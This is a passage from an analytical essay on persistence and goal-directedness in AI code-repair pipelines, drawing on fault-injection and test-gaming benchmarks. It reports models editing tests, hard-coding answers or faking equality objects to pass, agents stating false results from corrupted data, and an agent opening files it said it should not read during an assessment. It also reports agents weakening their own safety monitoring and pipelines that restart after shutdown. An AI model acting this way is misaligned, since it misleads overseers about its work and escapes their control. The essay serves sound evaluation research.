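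Equifinality depends mostly on the model. A good model may repair thousands of different broken programs at the first attempt, so even the design with one attempt can reach the same end from many starts, which gives it equifinality without persistence. Identical retries make success more likely from starts where it was already possible, but it takes the fallback to bring the locked files into the basin of attraction.

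When a pipeline retries by repeating the same request, the failure determines only whether it tries again. A failed test triggers the same request whether the network dropped, the edit was wrong or the file was locked. An on-off thermostat works the same way, since its heater produces the same heat whether a cold night or an open window cooled the room.

The choice to stop or continue still matters a great deal. A pipeline that always made five edits, each overwriting the last, and never looked at the tests would succeed with probability 0.3, because only the final edit would count. With the same model and the same limit of five attempts, a pipeline that stops when the tests pass succeeds with probability 0.83. There is therefore a simple directive correlation between this choice and the state of the program, because stopping too early leaves the program broken and continuing after a good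 edit usually ruins it.

But different failures need different responses. Woo and colleagues sort errors by what a system should do next. It should repeat the action after a temporary network error, correct the value after an error that names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a pipeline that can only repeat or stop cannot respond correctly in all three cases.

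Showing a model the error message lets it respond appropriately but does not guarantee that it will. Woo and colleagues gave six open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, a temporary error in the output of a failed tool, where errors usually appear. (A tool is a function outside the model that it can call, such as one that reads a file.) The right response was to repeat the call, but five of the six did so in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one never did. They also cite an experiment on much smaller models with the opposite fault, in which a record of the failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. A builder therefore cannot predict how a pipeline will behave just from the information it passes to the model.

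### Experiments that make tools fail

Several teams have recently tested AI agents by making their tools fail on purpose. ToolMaze, a benchmark described in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), separates retrying from replanning. Each task requires a series of tool calls, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. A chosen tool fails either on the first call only or on every call. When it fails, it returns either an error message or, without warning, a wrong result such as a negative number of items in stock.

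A model counted as recovering if it repeated a call that had failed temporarily, found another way around a permanent failure, or gave up when there was no other way. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models whose instructions warned that tools might fail.

| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result without an error | 28% | 18% |

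The models did well in the top left cell, where repeating the call is enough. They recovered less than half as often when they needed a new plan or had to recognise that none existed. They did best on tasks with a single step that another tool could perform, and worse on tasks with no alternative or with many interacting routes.

The warning accounted for part of the success. Without any failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of the tasks. When there were temporary failures and error messages, it completed 49 per cent without a warning and 75.5 per cent with one. Its low score without the warning therefore reflects how it responded to errors more than an inability to do the tasks.

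Woo and colleagues used the same benchmark to test a different way of delivering errors. They left the failed call in the conversation and added a new message describing the failure and what to do about it. This raised the success rate on failures with error messages by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The gain shows that these models could use the diagnosis in the message, but not that they could diagnose failures themselves. The method produced no measurable gain on another benchmark, which also included silently corrupted results.

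In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with nine types of fault, using real files, databases and permission errors. Over 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 19 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Some of the faults were temporary, and each retry had a 50 per cent chance of clearing them. The others were permanent, so repeating the call could not help and used up one of the 20 steps allowed. On permanent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once reached the right answer in 45 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent for those that repeated it twice and 11 per cent for those that repeated it three or more times. Repetition did not necessarily cause the failures, because agents repeated calls more often after permission errors, which were also the hardest faults to overcome, with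 a success rate of 7 per cent.

Agents struggled with permission errors partly because the experiment did not let them change a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these errors rose from 10 to 82 per cent, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0 to 4 per cent. An additional route makes a system more plastic only if the system can find and use it.

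A more basic problem is that a retry begins only if something detects the failure. An agent given bad data may not detect it, like the thermostat with the faulty sensor. In one run, a faulty tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When faults returned incomplete or corrupted data, in 91 per cent of runs agents repeated the call at most once, and 28 per cent of those runs ended with the agent stating a false result as fact.

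Adding a checker helps with some of these failures. Kaynar and colleagues had a second model watch for errors while a program compared the numbers in the final answer with the tools' outputs. Together, these checks raised the overall success rate from 46 to 56 per cent and reduced false answers from 17 to 11 per cent. When the data were incomplete, false answers fell only from 38 to 32 per cent, because a total calculated from the wrong rows still matches the tool's output.

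The mix of faults also affects the results. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on problems that users and developers had reported in 1,774 public collections of tool software. About 91 per cent were permanent. Across 1,350 runs, the average score for completing the task was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. Over 90 per cent of the runs with faults still finished, so finishing was a poor sign of success. The team warns that people are more likely to report lasting problems than passing ones, which makes this a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday reliability.

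A recovery rate is hard to interpret without a description of the faults. Comparing designs requires testing each one on the same tasks and faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets out to compare recovery policies this way.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) applies a similar idea to single runs. The software records every response from an agent's tools, then runs the agent again with one response changed. The agent receives the recorded responses until it does something different. This comes close to the counterfactual comparison that Sommerhoff's definition requires. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 tests and the weakest passed 77. In most of the failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result.

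### "Tests pass" or "fault repaired"

Persistence and plasticity do not show whether the repair pipeline's target is a program that passes its tests or one that reads dates correctly, because the pipeline usually reaches both or neither. Altering a test so that a correct program fails it can separate the two. Suppose the specification states that 03/04 means 3 April, and the altered test expects 4 March. A pipeline directed at repairing the fault will leave the correct function alone and report the bad test, while one directed at passing the tests will make the function return 4 March.

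In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) applied this method to two collections of programming tasks. They told the models to follow the specification when it conflicted with the tests, and not to modify the tests. A pass therefore meant that the model had violated the specification or the instructions. When they changed one expected answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of the short programming puzzles. A model's apparent target can depend on its surroundings as well as its training.

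The models passed the tests in several ways. Some edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that counted as equal to anything. In one variation the researchers made the tests read-only, which stopped the editing but not the other methods. This is plasticity in the usual sense, but towards passing the tests.

Retrying made the problem somewhat worse. When models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate rose from 80 to 83 per cent on the original tasks and from 33 to 38 per cent on tasks with contradictory tests. Letting the models stop and refer the task to a person reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tasks from 54 to 9 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

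Retrying can raise the proportion of passes that are shortcuts even if the model never becomes more inclined to take them. Suppose half the tasks are within a model's abilities and half are too hard. Each attempt at an easier task has a 0.3 chance of producing a real repair. Each attempt at any task also has a 0.05 chance of passing by a shortcut, such as hard-coding the answers the tests expect. With one attempt per task, 20 per cent of tasks pass, and 25 per cent of those passes are shortcuts. With up to five attempts, 56 per cent pass, and 32 per cent of those passes are shortcuts. The proportion rises because the loop usually ends with a real repair on an easier task, but on a hard task it continues until a shortcut passes or the attempts run out.

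However, an altered test is not perfect evidence of the target. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the test and openly report the change. The agent may have disobeyed an instruction not to touch the tests, but it has not tried to pass off a broken program as a working one. Experimenters should therefore read the agent's report as well as count the passes.

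Phan and colleagues avoid obvious contradictions in their own benchmark. They give agents difficult tasks that look possible, make clear that they expect honest work, and leave a clue to a shortcut, such as a file that contains the answer. Nine agents took or attempted the shortcuts at overall rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. A low rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because an agent that ignored the planted shortcuts might still take others. In a separate example, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for an assessment of its own abilities. After seven failed checks, it looked for a colleague's accepted designs, wrote that it should not read them, and opened the file in its next step. It persisted in seeking an accepted design, but in a way that defeated the purpose of the assessment.

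Another method is to add tests that the pipeline cannot see. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked combinations of features that the specification already required. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and in several cases widened it.

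Some of the gap may reflect limited ability, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating all of it as a sign that an agent was gaming the visible tests. A programmer who sincerely wants a working database may still fail to make its parts work together, and weaker models did have larger gaps. Some runs are clearer evidence of gaming. In one, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a memorised table, which nobody would write in an honest attempt to translate new programs. Altered tests separate the two targets better, because building the software badly isn't enough to pass them and a model has to depart from what it should build.

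### Which part has the goal

In the design with identical retries, the model receives one request and writes one edit. It keeps no record of earlier attempts, so it has no course to return to. The checking program runs the tests and reports the result in the same way whether the program is finished or broken, and the loop only counts attempts, up to five. Only the whole pipeline continues after a failure and gets from many different broken programs to passing tests. By the behavioural criteria, the goal therefore belongs to the pipeline as a whole, just as it takes both the thermostat's metal strip and the heater to keep a room at 20°C.

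Replacing the model may change how often the pipeline succeeds, but the pipeline still tends towards passing the tests. Replacing the tests makes the pipeline tend towards a different program. The tests set the target, as the dial does on a thermostat, but they do not pursue it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler developed this kind of arrangement into a general proposal. He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources, rather than a single agent pursuing long-term goals. In a repair pipeline, one service could propose an edit, another could run the tests and a third could write the report. None of them would need a goal that lasted beyond its own step.

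Drexler's proposal shows that a system can be persistent even if none of its parts is, so bounding the parts is not enough to bound the system. If someone deletes the limit of five attempts, the same services will work on an impossible task until the money runs out. The advantage of this arrangement is that the limit is an ordinary line of code, which an engineer can read and change without interpreting the model.

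Flint held that some AI systems are optimizing systems without being agents, but his reviewer objected that he gave no example of such an AI system, only trees. A pipeline that repeats identical retries around a bounded model is a modest example. It has a target, a basin and some resistance to perturbation, but no part of it needs to plan beyond a single edit. The reviewer could still reply that such a system becomes powerful only if the model inside it is an agent.

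The model can have the goal too. Many coding models run the tests themselves and keep editing within what the outer loop counts as one attempt. A researcher can check whether the persistence comes from the model by removing the outer loop and seeing whether the model continues after a failed test. In the replanning design it often will, so the model and the pipeline may both be goal-directed. Their goals may also conflict. If a test is wrong and the model refuses to write code that satisfies it, the loop will keep requesting that code.

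Companies define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. Identical retries could meet OpenAI's definition if the loop counts as part of the system, but they do not meet Anthropic's, because fixed code decides what happens after each failure. Lassiter and Bent also distinguish reactive systems, which follow rules that link conditions to actions, from deliberative ones, which reason about a representation of their surroundings. The loop and the fixed fallback are reactive, even if the model they call is deliberative.

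Some evidence suggests that a pipeline's persistence depends more on the whole system than on the model's size. Iannillo and colleagues tested two models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three frameworks that organise tool calls and errors differently. When tools failed, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the frameworks differed in how well they coped with faults. The team regards the evidence about frameworks as suggestive. Among six open models on ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 18 percentage points on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Neither result extends to all models, but both count against assuming that a pipeline gets its persistence from a larger model.

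### Persistence at a task and persistence against a stop

The general definition of persistence covers both a pipeline that carries on after a dropped connection and one that carries on after someone has told it to stop, since a stop order can be just another perturbation. The second kind of persistence is more worrying, and a pipeline can have one kind without the other. For example, a planner may try ten ways around a broken tool and still halt as soon as its user asks.

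Persisting despite a shutdown doesn't require planning either. Many servers run a supervisor program, which restarts other programs that end unexpectedly. If the supervisor cannot distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown, it will restart a repair pipeline that an operator has just switched off. This is an identical retry of the whole pipeline, and it has the same defect as an identical retry within the pipeline, because the supervisor acts regardless of why the pipeline ended.

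The locked file raises the same problem for a replanning pipeline. Woo and colleagues treat a lack of permission as a reason to stop and tell the user. Kaynar and colleagues tested what happens when agents may change the permissions themselves, and counted the resulting answers as recoveries. Each policy is right for some locks. A file may be locked because a program crashed while using it or because its owner does not want it changed, and the error message may be identical. It becomes more important for a system to respond according to why an obstacle is there as it gains more ways around it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened safety monitoring during routine work. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

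One of Flint's readers argued that as AI systems become robust to more perturbations, these may come to include people's attempts to turn them off. This does not follow automatically, because a system that can work around broken tools may still not resist being turned off. But a high recovery rate is not evidence that a system will stop on request, since fault-injection experiments mostly reward getting past the obstacle.

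One remedy is to define the target more broadly. ToolMaze already counts giving up as a recovery when no route remains. A builder could make the target "the fault is repaired, or an authorised person has said stop and the pipeline has stopped". A pipeline with this target can be just as persistent after a dropped connection, but a stop order no longer takes it further from its target. A researcher can test whether a particular pipeline has this target by sending the order halfway through a run, when an untried route is still available, and seeing whether the pipeline tries that route.
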